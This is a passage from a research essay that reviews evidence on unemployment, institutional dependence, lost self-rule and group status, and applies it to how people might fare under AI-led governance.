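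Howley and Knight looked at much smaller areas, English neighbourhoods of about 1,500 people. On a 36-point scale of psychological well-being, employed people scored 1.86 points higher than unemployed people in neighbourhoods where 4 per cent of working-age residents were involuntarily out of work, and 0.52 points higher where the rate was 56 per cent, the highest in the study. The gap was much smaller at that rate but did not close, and very few neighbourhoods come near it. They estimated that about half of the narrowing came from lower well-being among people with jobs, although that half was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

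Hajdu and Hajdu (2020), in *Does the unemployment rate moderate the well-being disadvantage of the unemployed?*, found the opposite pattern across Europe. They analysed surveys of 130,264 people in 19 countries between 2002 and 2017. The unemployed were about one point less satisfied with their lives than the employed, and the gap widened by 0.26 points for every ten-percentage-point rise in regional unemployment. A simpler analysis of the same data found no link. The widening appeared only when they allowed for unemployment hurting more in some regions than others for unrelated reasons, such as different benefit rules. Unlike Clark, they surveyed different people in each wave, so they could not compare the same person before and after losing a job.

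These findings conflict less than they seem to. A high unemployment rate may weaken the norm to work, which would make unemployment easier to bear, but it also makes jobs harder to find, which would make it harder to bear. Hajdu and Hajdu found that the gap widened for unemployed people who were looking for work and barely changed for those who were not, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. They also point out that studies that measure the norm directly tend to support the theory. One of these used votes on cutting unemployment benefit to measure local attitudes to work, and found that the unemployed were less satisfied where support for the cuts was stronger.

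Norms may also change more slowly than unemployment rates. *Well-being and unemployment during the Great Recession* followed 15,798 people in Britain from 1998 to 2014. During the recession, the social norm effect disappeared in areas of high unemployment, although a quick change in attitudes should have strengthened it there.

### If nearly everyone lost work at once

Marienthal is the closest thing to a test of this, since almost the whole village lost its work together. The villagers became apathetic even though their neighbors were also out of work. But they also had very little money, and people in their country still expected a grown man to have a job.

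In a rich society where AI did nearly all the work, neither condition would necessarily hold, because people would have no job openings to hope for and, eventually, no employed neighbours to compare themselves with. The evidence on retirement suggests that many would then rate their lives more highly than unemployed people do today, particularly if their income was secure. Their life satisfaction might return to what it was before they lost their work.

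The years before that point could be much worse. Suppose AI had taken a third of all jobs and was taking more each year. Most adults would still work and might still look down on those who did not, and anyone looking for a job would also have poor prospects. If the recession evidence is a guide, the unemployed would not quickly feel better as their numbers grew.

A government could try to shorten this period by treating everyone as retired, but it is doubtful that the label would work for young people. Retirement is respected partly because it usually follows decades of work, and nearly all the German retirees had had careers of some kind. Nobody knows how the label would affect someone who went straight from school into retirement. Polls about a world without work can't show this either, because they record only what people expect to feel.

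Losing work could also harm more than life satisfaction. If the people of Marienthal had been given pensions and told that they had earned them, they might well have rated their life satisfaction higher, but it's less clear that they would have gone back to using the library.

### Workers whose jobs AI has taken

Surveys in early 2026 found few workers who said they had lost their jobs to AI. Gallup's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* (James and Pendell, 2026) reports that only 1 per cent of Americans who were out of work because of a layoff named AI or automation as the main reason. Others mentioned restructuring or cost-cutting, and AI may have prompted some of those decisions without the workers knowing. The survey did not measure how the workers felt. Psychiatric Times (2026) warns that involuntary job loss can be a psychiatric emergency, citing depression, suicide and a raised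 risk of death that can persist for decades, but its evidence comes from research on job loss in general. People replaced by software may blame themselves less than people replaced by a colleague, or they may find it harder to imagine being needed again.

More is known about people who still have jobs. Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI and Worker Well-being*, used Finnish data from 2018 to 2023 and found no systematic link between how intensively people used AI and how satisfied they were with their work, though those personally involved with AI were more engaged in their jobs. But using AI at work is different from being in an occupation that AI threatens. A study summarised by IZA, a labour-economics institute, found that workers in exposed occupations had become less satisfied with their lives since 2015 and more worried about their jobs and finances, but it detected no change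 in anxiety or depression. In the German panel, men's satisfaction fell years before they lost their jobs, so some of these workers may already be feeling the effects of a future job loss.

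## What does long dependence on institutions do to people?

In a prison, a nursing home or an old-fashioned mental hospital, the staff organise the day, and residents may go for years without deciding when to eat or go to bed. The sociologist Erving Goffman wrote the most influential account of such places after spending a year in the mid-1950s observing patients at St Elizabeths, a mental hospital in Washington that held about 7,000 people.

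Goffman (1961), in *On the Characteristics of Total Institutions*, examined how inmates adjust to places where large numbers of people live and work together, cut off from wider society, and lead "an enclosed, formally administered round of life". Inmates answer to the same staff all day, whereas most adults sleep, work and relax in different places under different authorities, and can at least go home if a boss humiliates them.

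If one AI system decided a man's disability claim, heard his appeal, ran his hospital and policed his street, then like an inmate, he would have no separate authority to turn to. AI-led governance would not need to confine people, however, and they would presumably keep their homes and friends.

Goffman described several ways inmates cope. Some withdraw and ignore everything beyond their immediate surroundings. Some openly refuse to cooperate, though this is usually an early phase. Others build a contented life out of what the institution offers, which Goffman called colonization. Converts adopt the staff's view of them and try to be perfect inmates. Most do what he called "playing it cool", using whichever of these approaches suits the occasion to get out with as little damage as possible.

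A survey of well-being would count the colonized as having adapted successfully, and a survey of legitimacy would probably count the converts the same way. When there is no conflict, an observer might not be able to tell either group from the people playing it cool. Playing it cool makes most sense for someone who expects to leave, so if AI rule were permanent, more people might settle in or withdraw.

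Goffman did not count how many inmates responded in each way, and he had no comparison group. Many of the people he watched had serious mental illnesses, which can themselves make people withdraw.

### The illness or the ward?

The psychiatrist John Wing and the sociologist George Brown tried to separate the two causes by comparing women with schizophrenia in three British hospitals where daily life was very different. Their *Institutionalism and Schizophrenia* (1970) tested whether a poor social environment makes patients' condition worse. In 1960, the poverty of patients' surroundings was strongly associated with "clinical poverty", meaning blunted emotion, little speech and social withdrawal, according to a summary by Curson, Pantelis and colleagues (1992).

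That could have happened because staff gave the most withdrawn patients the least to do. Wing and Brown therefore followed the patients for eight years, as conditions in the hospitals changed. Some patients became less withdrawn, and of the changes, spending less time doing nothing was most closely linked to this improvement. Many remained severely ill, so the ward seems to have made the illness worse but not to have been its only cause.

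Wing reported in the book's chapter *The nature of institutionalism in mental hospitals* that patients also viewed discharge less favourably the longer they had been in hospital, whatever their age or clinical condition. He considered this "gradual acquiescence" the central feature of institutionalism. But patients who wanted to go may have left sooner, so that the reluctant ones remained, much as the people who suffer most from unemployment tend to find work again. And after twenty years many patients had no home or job to go back to, so some of their reluctance may have been reasonable.

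### Getting decisions back

Most prisoners expect to be released, so research on them can show what happens when people start making their own decisions again. Edward Zamble and Frank Porporino interviewed men as they entered Canadian prisons in the 1980s and again over the following year or so. Distress was worst at first and then eased. How the men handled problems hardly changed, so the researchers compared prison to a deep freeze. This suggests that people can live under close control for a year or more without losing their earlier habits, although these men had often coped badly before prison too.

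Very long prison sentences may have larger effects. In 2013, Marieke Liem and Maarten Kunst published interviews with 25 people in the Boston area who had served life sentences, typically spending about two decades in prison. Many described distrust of others and trouble making decisions. Most had killed someone before going to prison, and the study was small and had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effects of prison from those of their earlier lives.

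Ingrid Binswanger and colleagues traced 30,237 people after their release from prison in Washington State. In the first two weeks, their risk of death was 12.7 times that of other residents of the same age, sex and race. Drug overdose was the leading cause, and people lose their tolerance for drugs when they have been away from them. The return of freedom can therefore be dangerous in itself, but the study is poor evidence that prisoners cannot cope with freedom in general.

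Released prisoners also return to a country that other people have kept running. A population taking its government back from AI might not have that advantage.

### Plants, films and visitors

Dannefer, Kelley and Okunade (2026), in *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, describe conventional American nursing homes as total institutions, where residents commonly eat at fixed times in assigned seats. They retell an episode in which a researcher with nursing training was spoon-feeding pudding to a resident called Emily and began to wonder whether Emily needed the help. The researcher guided Emily's hand a few times, then put the pudding in front of her, and Emily ate the whole dish by herself. When the staff heard, they said they knew but did not have time.

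Staff do things for people who could do them for themselves partly because they are short of time, which an AI carer might not be. The psychologists Margret Baltes and Hans-Werner Wahl identified another cause, a "dependency-support script" in which staff treat residents as needing help whether or not they do. In Baltes's observations, residents who waited for help with dressing usually got attention along with it, while staff tended to ignore those who dressed themselves. Residents may learn to do less for themselves because it brings them company.

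The best-known attempt to reverse this kind of dependence is Langer and Rodin's *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), an experiment with 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. At a meeting on the fourth floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves, could arrange their rooms as they liked and should speak up about anything they wanted changed. The administrator also offered each of them a plant to look after and a choice of nights to see a film. At a meeting on the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for making residents happy. These residents also received plants, but the nurses watered them, and the staff chose each resident's film night.

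Three weeks later, nurses who did not know the hypothesis rated 93 per cent of the fourth-floor group as improved overall and 71 per cent of the second-floor group as declined. *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, in the World Database of Happiness, lists average happiness scores that rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second, but those scores cover only 45 people, about half the residents.

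A more basic weakness of the experiment was that Langer and Rodin randomly assigned treatments to the two floors, not to individual residents. A bout of flu or an unusually kind nurse on one floor could have produced the same results, and adding more residents on those floors would not have ruled this out.

Eighteen months later, Rodin and Langer found that nurses still rated the fourth-floor group more favourably. They also reported that 7 of its 47 members had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second floor. The difference in deaths made the experiment famous, but the journal later published a correction. The psychologist Christopher Green (2014), writing to a mailing list for psychology teachers, said the correction lowered the test statistic for this difference from 3.14 to 1.74, which gives a p-value of 0.08. If the treatment had made no difference to survival, chance would produce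 a gap at least this large about one time in twelve. The Skeptic's *Hotels and houseplants* estimates that the original paper has been cited over 900 times and the correction perhaps three times.

The correction leaves open whether responsibility helped people live longer. Green calculated that the odds of dying were 2.4 times as high on the second floor. That would be a huge effect if real, but twenty deaths are too few to tell whether it is.

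Later work supports the more modest claim that residents feel better when they have more choice. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* reports that 14 residents given a similar message and real opportunities to make choices gained in perceived competence and self-esteem relative to 14 others. In *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care*, Moilanen, Kangasniemi and colleagues (2020) found 46 studies of how older residents experience autonomy, but controlled experiments that follow residents' health for years are much rarer.

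Richard Schulz ran a better-designed experiment, also published in 1976. He randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups. One group could decide when a student would visit and for how long. A second group had no say over the same visits but knew about them in advance. A third group received them unannounced, and a fourth had no visits. After two months, residents who controlled their visits were healthier, more active and more hopeful than those whose visitors came unannounced. But residents who only knew when to expect a visitor did about equally well.

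That result suggests that some of the benefit people get from control comes from knowing what will happen. An AI system that governed people might therefore spare them a good deal of distress by publishing its rules and keeping to them, even if they had no influence over it.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa went back 24, 30 and 42 months after the experiment, when the visits had stopped. They reported in 1978 that residents who had controlled or predicted their visits had declined sharply in health and zest for life, while the other groups had stayed fairly stable. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that the results differed from those of the Connecticut experiment because the control came from a different source. Langer and Rodin had told residents that they were capable of running their own lives, which remained true after the researchers left. Schulz's residents had control only over a student's visits,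 which stopped when the experiment ended.

With about ten people in each group, a few illnesses could explain much of the decline. If the finding is right, giving people influence and then taking it away may do more harm than never giving it. An AI government that consulted people often in its first few years and then stopped might therefore leave the whole population worse off than if it had never consulted them.

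### Is helplessness learned?

Both nursing-home experiments drew on the theory of learned helplessness. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) recounts how Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, two of the theory's originators, came to reverse it. The theory began with a 1967 experiment in which they gave one group of dogs electric shocks that the dogs could end by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group was paired with one from the first and received the same shocks, which stopped only when its partner pressed the panel. A third group received no shocks. Later, all the dogs could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. Dogs from the first and third groups learned to do so easily, but those that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks mostly failed to learn.

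Since the first two groups had received identical shocks, only control could explain the difference. Maier and Seligman defined control in terms of two probabilities. An animal can control an outcome if, for at least one thing it might do,

P(outcome | it acts) ≠ P(outcome | it does not act).

When the two probabilities are equal for everything the animal can do, its behaviour makes no difference. According to the original theory, the dogs learned this and expected it to remain true, so they stopped trying.

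The theory did not easily explain why the effect wore off after two or three days, since animals do not usually forget an important lesson so fast. In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed the theory. They concluded that passivity is an unlearned, default response to prolonged bad events, and that animals avoid it by learning that they have control.

The evidence comes mainly from experiments on male rats, some of which could stop shocks to their tails by turning a wheel. Baratta and colleagues explain that prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin-producing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem, which produces the passivity and fear. When a rat can stop the shock, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits those cells. To test this, researchers switched off that part of the cortex with a drug. The rats still turned the wheel as well as ever, but afterwards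 they behaved as if they had had no control. When researchers instead activated the region in rats that could not stop the shocks, those rats later escaped normally. The brainstem cells stay oversensitive for only a few days, which explains why the effect is so brief.

Being able to stop shocks also protected male rats from a different source of stress. When another rat defeated them a week later, they were largely unaffected, even though the defeat took place on a different floor with different experimenters. Rats that had this control as adolescents kept some protection into adulthood.

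These findings should be applied to people with care. In female rats, control gave no protection, apparently because they turned the wheel out of habit, using brain circuits that do not detect control. Control did protect them when researchers blocked a dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex. Even in males, control did not reduce the stress-hormone response to shock. There is some evidence from people. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, volunteers became passive after unpleasant sounds they could not control, and a later period of control reversed this. However, a session of unpleasant sounds is very different from twenty years in an institution.

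The reversal changes what the theory predicts about AI rule. Under the original version, even good things should make people passive if they arrive regardless of what people do. Maier and Seligman had expected free food to interfere with animals' later learning. Under the revised version, passivity follows prolonged bad events, so a population that AI looked after well would not become helpless in this way. But its members might cope poorly when something went wrong if they had rarely stopped anything bad themselves.

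The definition of control also distinguishes being cared for from being unable to affect one's care. A nursing-home resident who cannot lift a spoon depends on her nurse completely, yet she has control if the nurse comes when she rings and brings what she asks for. Her neighbour, who can walk and feed himself, needs much less care but has less influence over it, because breakfast comes at seven whatever he says. People could likewise depend on AI for nearly everything and still affect what it did for them, provided it responded to them. The man with the damaged back lacks that influence if new medical evidence never changes the outcome of his review.

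### Small choices and large decisions

Hardly any of Langer and Rodin's residents can have had much say over living in a nursing home with failing health, and choosing a film did not change that. If the results are sound, small choices can benefit people even when they have no control over large decisions. But no group in the experiment had a say in large matters, so the results cannot show how far small choices made up for lacking one. Schulz's experiment has the same limitation.

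Nursing-home reforms come closer to combining the two. Dannefer and colleagues describe an American home that let residents decide when to get up and what to have for breakfast, and let them stay in the same room when their needs changed instead of moving to another unit as before. Deaths, infections and falls dropped. Because the home made these changes together, nobody can tell whether the benefit came from the daily choices or from keeping the same room and neighbours.

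Evidence about the largest decision, whether to enter a home, is suggestive but weak. In his 1975 book *Helplessness*, Seligman recounted a study of 55 women who had applied to an old people's home. Of the 17 who said they had no alternative, 16 died within ten weeks; of the 38 who had one, one died in the initial period. The women without alternatives may have been much sicker to begin with. *The utility of Selective Optimization with Compensation for promoting adjustment and well-being* examined more directly whether residents of an assisted-living facility adjusted better if they felt they had a say in moving there. But residents who settled in happily may remember having more say than they did.

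Small choices can even help an institution keep control. Goffman noticed that staff rewarded obedience with minor privileges that inmates had taken for granted outside, such as a cigarette or a cup of coffee. Much of inmates' lives came to revolve around getting and keeping these privileges. An AI government could similarly offer people many choices about their daily lives in return for obedience.

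People can also use small acts to reject the larger arrangement they live under. *Flipping Patients and Frames* describes an episode in Primo Levi's account of Auschwitz, in which an older prisoner urged him to keep washing, even in filthy water. The man explained that prisoners still had the power to refuse their consent. Levi at first thought washing was absurd, but he came to see it as a way to preserve his self-respect, not to make up for what the camp had taken from him.

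## How have whole peoples fared after losing self-rule or dominance?

A people that loses self-rule has no outside society to return to, as released prisoners do, because its courts, schools and leaders come under the new authority. That makes conquered peoples a closer parallel than prisoners are to a population under AI-led governance. But conquerors have usually also killed people, taken land and banned languages, which makes it hard to tell how much of the harm came from losing self-rule.

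### Did colonial subjects need to depend on someone?

Octave Mannoni, a French official who spent about twenty years in Madagascar, argued in *Prospero and Caliban* (1950) that some peoples were psychologically suited to being ruled. He thought the Malagasy grew up depending on their dead ancestors and readily transferred that dependence to Europeans. In his account, they were content while the relationship held but came to feel inferior if it failed or if they began to demand equality. Each step towards equality, he thought, made the remaining differences harder to bear. He also claimed that peoples who were later colonised had unconsciously wished for the Europeans to come, citing legends about strangers who would arrive by sea with gifts.

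The Martinican psychiatrist Fanon (1952) replied in *Black Skin, White Masks* that colonial rule had produced the behaviour Mannoni described. He compared Mannoni to a doctor who blames a patient's varicose veins on weak vein walls when the patient's job keeps him standing ten hours a day. He also argued that if islanders had welcomed shipwrecked Europeans, they had done so out of courtesy.

The two also disagreed about seven dreams that Mannoni had collected from six children and a cook. Most were terrifying, with black bulls or Senegalese soldiers chasing the dreamer. Mannoni treated them as evidence about the Malagasy unconscious. Fanon argued that real violence could explain a child's dream about soldiers with rifles, without any need for a complex. He pointed out that France had sent Senegalese soldiers to Madagascar, and that a witness at a trial there described one of them forcing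 his head into a bucket of water on a French interrogator's orders. Fanon put the number of Malagasy killed in this period at 80,000, or one in fifty, though historians still dispute the figure.

The Tunisian writer Albert Memmi described in *The Colonizer and the Colonized* (1957) how colonial rule could appear to justify itself. Colonisers kept their subjects out of government for so long that the subjects lost the habit of governing and eventually stopped asking to take part. The colonisers then cited this passivity as proof that their subjects could not rule themselves.

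Chassler defends Mannoni in *Reading Mannoni's Prospero and Caliban Before Reading Black Skin, White Masks*, arguing that his book is a critique of colonialism and a more cogent one than Fanon allowed. But Mannoni could not have shown that the need for dependence existed before French rule. France had annexed Madagascar in 1896, so the children whose dreams he collected had lived only under the French. Similarly, if people said after thirty years of AI administration that they couldn't manage without it, this would not show that they had needed it at the start.

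Fanon wrote that a colonised man begins to suffer from not being white to the degree that white people discriminate against him and treat him as worthless. If the harm depends on such treatment, an AI government that treated people with respect might avoid much of it. But Fanon also doubted that any earthly personality could survive if Martians colonised the Earth.

### Suicide and self-government in British Columbia

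People who regain control over their affairs should feel abandoned if Mannoni was right, and start to recover if Fanon and Memmi were right. First Nations communities in British Columbia provide a rough test. Canadian governments had banned their ceremonies, sent their children to residential schools and run most of their public services. By the late 1980s, some communities, officially called bands, had taken back much more control than others.

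*Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (Chandler and Lalonde, 1998) compared youth suicide rates across all 196 bands, using coroners' records for 1987 to 1992. The two psychologists believed that people resist suicidal impulses partly because they feel connected to their own future, and that young people find it harder to feel this connection when their culture is in disarray. No agency measured cultural continuity, so the researchers used six yes-or-no markers from government records.

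| Marker | Suicide rate with it | Suicide rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Most pupils attend a band-run school | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Early legal steps to secure traditional land | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Some control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |
| A building for cultural use | 99.4 | 128.7 |

Bands with none of the six markers had 137.5 suicides a year per 100,000 people aged 15 to 24. Bands with all six had no suicides in that age group, and the decline in the rate as the number of markers rose was statistically significant.

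In *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada’s First Nations*, Chandler and Lalonde repeated the analysis for 1993 to 2000 and included adults. All six markers were again associated with lower suicide rates, as were two new ones, a band council with a majority of women and local control of child and family services. Poverty did not explain the pattern, since an index of crowding, unemployment, schooling and similar measures had a correlation of only 0.11 with suicide, which was not statistically significant. A 2007 study they wrote with Darcy Hallett found almost no youth suicide in the few bands where at least half the members could hold a conversation in their own language.

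One objection is that the bands are tiny. The average band had about 90 people aged 15 to 24, so even at the high suicide rate for Native youth across the province, it would have had about one youth suicide every ten years. Chandler and Lalonde emphasize that 111 of the 196 bands, or 57 per cent, had none, but there were only 97 youth suicides in all. If every band had been the same size and had faced the same risk, chance alone would have left about 61 per cent of them with none, so a band without suicides may simply have been lucky.

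Chandler and Lalonde anticipated this objection and grouped the bands into 29 larger tribal councils, whose rates still ranged from zero to 633. They later found that mostly the same communities had low rates in both periods, which luck would not explain. Luck is also unlikely to explain the difference between bands with and without self-government. The published rates imply two suicides among the 2,201 young people in self-governing bands, compared with about thirteen if those bands had had the same rate as the others. But two is a very small number, and youth suicides tend to cluster, so a single cluster in one of these bands would have closed much of the gap.

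It is harder to tell which way the causation runs, because a community that is already doing well is better placed to win a negotiation with Ottawa and to run its own clinic afterwards. Chandler and Lalonde accept that some third factor might explain both self-government and low suicide rates. They also considered whether governments had handed over control of child services where fewer children were in care to begin with. To learn much more, researchers would need to follow the same bands before and after they gained control.

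The effect of self-government also can't be isolated, because every self-governing band had other markers too, and all but two had at least five others. "Cultural continuity" may not be the best name for what the markers measure. Owning a fire engine isn't obviously cultural, and most of the markers are about who runs things. The one plainly cultural marker, a building for cultural use, had one of the weakest links with suicide. The results fit a benefit from control at least as well as a benefit from culture, and they don't support Mannoni's view that subject peoples do best when someone else is in charge.

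### Tribes that took over federal programmes

A 1975 US law let Native American tribes take over programmes that federal officials had run for them. Matthew Krepps and Richard Caves studied tribal forestry and reported in 1994 that when tribal workers replaced federal ones, output per worker rose and the timber sold for more. Stephen Cornell and Joseph Kalt, who led a long-running Harvard project on reservation economies, concluded that lasting economic success was very rare where outsiders made the major decisions.

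Whether self-rule helped depended on its form. Christian Dippel found in 2014 that, well over a century after the US government had put several formerly independent bands on one reservation, incomes on such reservations were about 30 per cent lower than on others. People there shared a government that their ancestors had not chosen to share.

Tribes decided whether to take over a programme, and the better-organised ones were probably more likely to do so, which is the same problem as in British Columbia. Even if taking over did cause the gains, they may not apply to AI. It isn't surprising that a tribe manages its forest better than a distant official, because the tribe loses money when the forest is badly managed and the official still gets his salary. An AI might manage it better than either. The economic case for self-rule depends on the outside ruler being careless or ill-informed, and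 AI-led governance would appeal to people because it might be neither.

### Fear of losing first place

Groups that lost a dominant position, or feared that they would, may be a better guide to how people would react to AI than colonised peoples, who were at the bottom of the hierarchy. Humans are used to being at the top.

The political scientist Mutz (2018) argued in *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote* that this kind of fear helped elect Donald Trump. White Americans were hearing that they would soon be a minority, and Americans in general were hearing that China might overtake them. Mutz compared the answers that just over 1,200 people gave to a panel survey in October 2012 with the answers the same people gave in October 2016. People whose income had fallen, who had lost a job or who felt worse off were no more likely than others to move towards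 Trump. People were more likely to do so if they had risen in social dominance orientation, which is a preference for hierarchy between groups over equality. Earlier research had found that this preference rises when people feel their group is under threat.

Voters thought the Democratic candidate had moved much further from their own views on trade, which raised the probability of a Republican vote by almost five percentage points, compared with about one point for rising social dominance orientation. In a separate survey of 3,214 people, those who thought that whites, Christians and men faced more discrimination than minorities, Muslims and women were more likely to support Trump. In this survey, the link between lacking a college degree and supporting Trump disappeared when Mutz controlled for status threat, but not when she controlled for economic hardship.

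*Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* (Morgan, 2018) reanalysed the same data and disputed how Mutz had classified the questions. Mutz's measures of status threat included opposition to free trade and the belief that China threatened American jobs, both of which Morgan counted as material interests. Among white respondents, people without a degree were 24.2 percentage points more likely to favour Trump over Clinton, after adjustment for background. Adjusting for Morgan's list of material interests as well cut the gap to 7.3 points, and adding views on immigration and foreign policy cut it to 1.0. Adjusting instead for status threat alone, on Morgan's narrower definition, cut it to 0.6. Morgan called the contest between the two explanations "probably a tie".

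Mutz's *Response to Morgan* (2018) cited a large body of research in which people's views on trade had little to do with their own industry or skills, and depended more on what they thought trade did to the country and how they felt about foreigners. This is a good answer to the claim that voters were protecting their own wages. But someone who believes that trade is ruining the national economy holds an economic belief, even if his own job is safe. Fiorina (2024) wrote of the exchange that "one woman's cultural variable may be another man's economic variable", and reanalyzing the same questions is unlikely to settle whether such views are cultural or economic.

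If Mutz is even partly right, people can react to a loss of dominance before it happens. White Americans were still the richest racial group in a very rich country. Resistance to AI rule might similarly peak before AI governs anyone, and among people who are doing well. Mutz also argues that a group threatens a dominant group's status only if it looks powerful, which a superintelligent AI would. But the study measured how people voted, so it cannot show whether they would have adjusted if the loss they feared had happened.

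### The Russian mortality crisis

Russia lost its dominant position when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. By 1994, life expectancy had fallen by about six years for Russian men, to under 58, and by about three years for women, to 71. This decline can't be attributed simply to the loss of superpower status, because in the same few years output collapsed, inflation destroyed savings, and hospitals and police forces stopped working properly.

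Russian men also drank heavily. In 2007, David Leon and colleagues attributed about 43 per cent of deaths among men aged 25 to 54 in the city of Izhevsk to hazardous drinking, which included drinking products not meant for consumption, such as cologne. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol had reduced deaths in the late 1980s, and Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller argued in 2013 that much of the later rise in deaths came from the end of that campaign. Lost standing could still have contributed to the deaths, because humiliated men may drink more.

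Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gained self-rule in 1991, yet life expectancy fell there too until the mid-1990s. A fall like Russia's can therefore happen without the loss of an empire. This is some evidence that the likelier causes are economic collapse and alcohol, which the Baltic countries shared with Russia.

Within Estonia, however, Mall Leinsalu and colleagues found that Estonian men's lead in life expectancy over Russian men grew from 0.4 years in 1989 to 6.1 years in 2000. The timing fits lost status and lost jobs equally well. Russians there had gone from belonging to the Soviet Union's dominant people to being a minority, many of them without citizenship. Many had also worked in Soviet heavy industry, which collapsed, and often spoke too little Estonian to get other work.

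### How closely do these cases resemble AI rule?

The ratings below are rough judgements. The last row assumes an AI government that is peaceful and keeps people prosperous, which is far from guaranteed. The table includes Hong Kong because it was unusually rich for a place under foreign rule.

| Case | Violence | Material loss | Cultural suppression | Foreignness of the ruler | Hope of reversal |
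|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madagascar under France | High | High | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| First Nations in British Columbia | Moderate | High | High | High | Partial |
| Native American tribes | High | High | High | High | Partial |
| White Americans in 2016 | None | Low | None | None | High |
| Russia in the 1990s | Low | High | Low | None | Moderate |
| Russians in Estonia after 1991 | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
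| Hong Kong in its last decades under Britain | Low | None | Low | High | Low |
| Peaceful, prosperous AI government | Low | None | Low | Extreme | Low or none |

Nobody can use these death rates to predict what would happen to people who lost only their self-rule. Every case with a large rise in deaths or suicides also involved severe material loss, and the colonial cases involved violence and cultural suppression as well.

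If everyone lost status together under AI rule, that would not be enough by itself to protect them. First Nations communities lost self-rule together, and many of them suffered terribly. Losing status together might still help people who were spared the other losses those communities went through.

The British Columbia findings also suggest a policy that an AI government could easily try. All 196 bands remained under the same Canadian state, but those with more control over their own schools, clinics and police tended to have fewer suicides. If that link is causal, people might fare better under an AI that left such services in local hands, even if they could not change the government above them.

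Hong Kong comes closest to the last row. The British government appointed its governor, and residents could not directly elect any legislators until 1991. By the 1990s they were rich and, on average, outlived people in Britain. Many families had fled there from mainland China, so they had in a sense chosen their foreign ruler. Nobody born under an AI government would have made that choice. Still, Hong Kong shows that a population can be healthy, busy and mostly peaceful for decades without governing itself. In 1984, Britain and China agreed to transfer the city to Chinese rule in 1997 without giving its residents a vote.

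## When do people accept a lower position, and when do they resist it?

Unlike Hong Kong, Kenya had an armed revolt against British rule in the 1950s. Social psychologists have several theories about why some low-ranking groups accept their position and others resist it. Nobody devised these theories with AI in mind, so applying them to AI rule requires extra assumptions, some of which are doubtful.

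### What people do about belonging to a low-ranking group

Tajfel and Turner (1979) noted in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* that the groups with the least had often not been the most resentful of those above them. Competition for the same land, money or power therefore cannot fully explain hostility between groups. Older studies had found Black Americans, French Canadians and New Zealand Māori belittling their own group and thinking well of the dominant one. Newer studies found the same groups rejecting that view and making political demands, although they were often less deprived than before.

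Tajfel and Turner's alternative, social identity theory, grew out of experiments in which researchers divided people into two groups on some trivial basis and asked them to share out money between pairs of anonymous strangers. Participants could not give any to themselves and had no quarrel with the other group. They still favoured their own group, and tended to accept a smaller sum for it if that put it further ahead of the other. This happened even when they knew that the division was random.

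To explain this, the theory assumes that people want to think well of themselves. Part of their self-image comes from the groups they belong to, such as a nation or a profession, and they judge those groups by comparing them with others. When their group compares badly, some people try to move to a higher-ranking one, as a miner's daughter does when she becomes a barrister and loses her accent. Tajfel and Turner called this individual mobility. Her move doesn't help the miners as a group, and it may deprive them of a leader.

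People who can't leave their group may instead change how they compare themselves with others, which Tajfel and Turner called social creativity. In one experiment, children given poor materials for building a hut began making things around it, where they had a better chance of outdoing the other group. People can also take pride in something others look down on, as in the slogan "Black is beautiful", or compare themselves with a group that is even worse off. The remaining option is social competition, in which the group tries to overturn the ranking through strikes, protests or revolt.

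Which of these responses people choose depends on what they believe about the ranking. If they think individuals can move into the higher group, they try to do so. If they don't, their response depends on whether they can imagine the ranking changing. A football team that finishes second still sees the champions as rivals, because a new season is coming. A group that sees its low rank as permanent and deserved may simply accept it. Tajfel and Turner expected groups to reject a low rank fastest when it seemed both unstable and illegitimate. They said less about a ranking that people consider unfair but can't imagine changing, which may be how many people would see AI rule.

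### Would humans act as one group?

The theory applies to AI rule only if people think of themselves mainly as humans, rather than as members of a religion, nation or occupation. Few people have much reason to do so now, since everyone they deal with is human. They would also have to see AI as something to compare themselves with, which they don't do with machines such as forklift trucks. Tajfel and Turner thought that groups mostly compare themselves with others that are similar, close by or hard to ignore. An AI that talks, reasons and turns down benefit claims would be similar to people in some ways and hard to ignore. But if people came to see AI as an impersonal force, like the weather, they might stop comparing themselves with it, and their self-respect might recover.

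The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether people already treat AI as a rival group. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they listed ten human traits that AI shares, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour and feeling love. About 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human traits. Several further experiments had the same result, including one that merely told people AI was improving.

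This looks like social creativity, with people putting more weight on the things AI can't do. Santoro and Monin also expected people to play down the traits that AI shares, but participants didn't. They considered logic as important to being human as before, so people may continue to mind that AI is better at it. Participants gave their ratings soon after reading an article, so the experiments can't show whether anyone felt better as a result. The strategy also depends on there being things that AI does badly. The list of distinctively human traits included humour and relationships, and some people already treat chatbots as companions.

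Applying the theory also assumes that nobody can cross the boundary. A person can't become an AI, but people could still rise by making themselves useful to one, as some colonial subjects did by working for the administration. Anyone who maintained the system or explained its rulings to the public might rank well above their neighbours. If the theory is right, they would also identify less with those neighbours, and the neighbours would lose some of the people best able to organise resistance.

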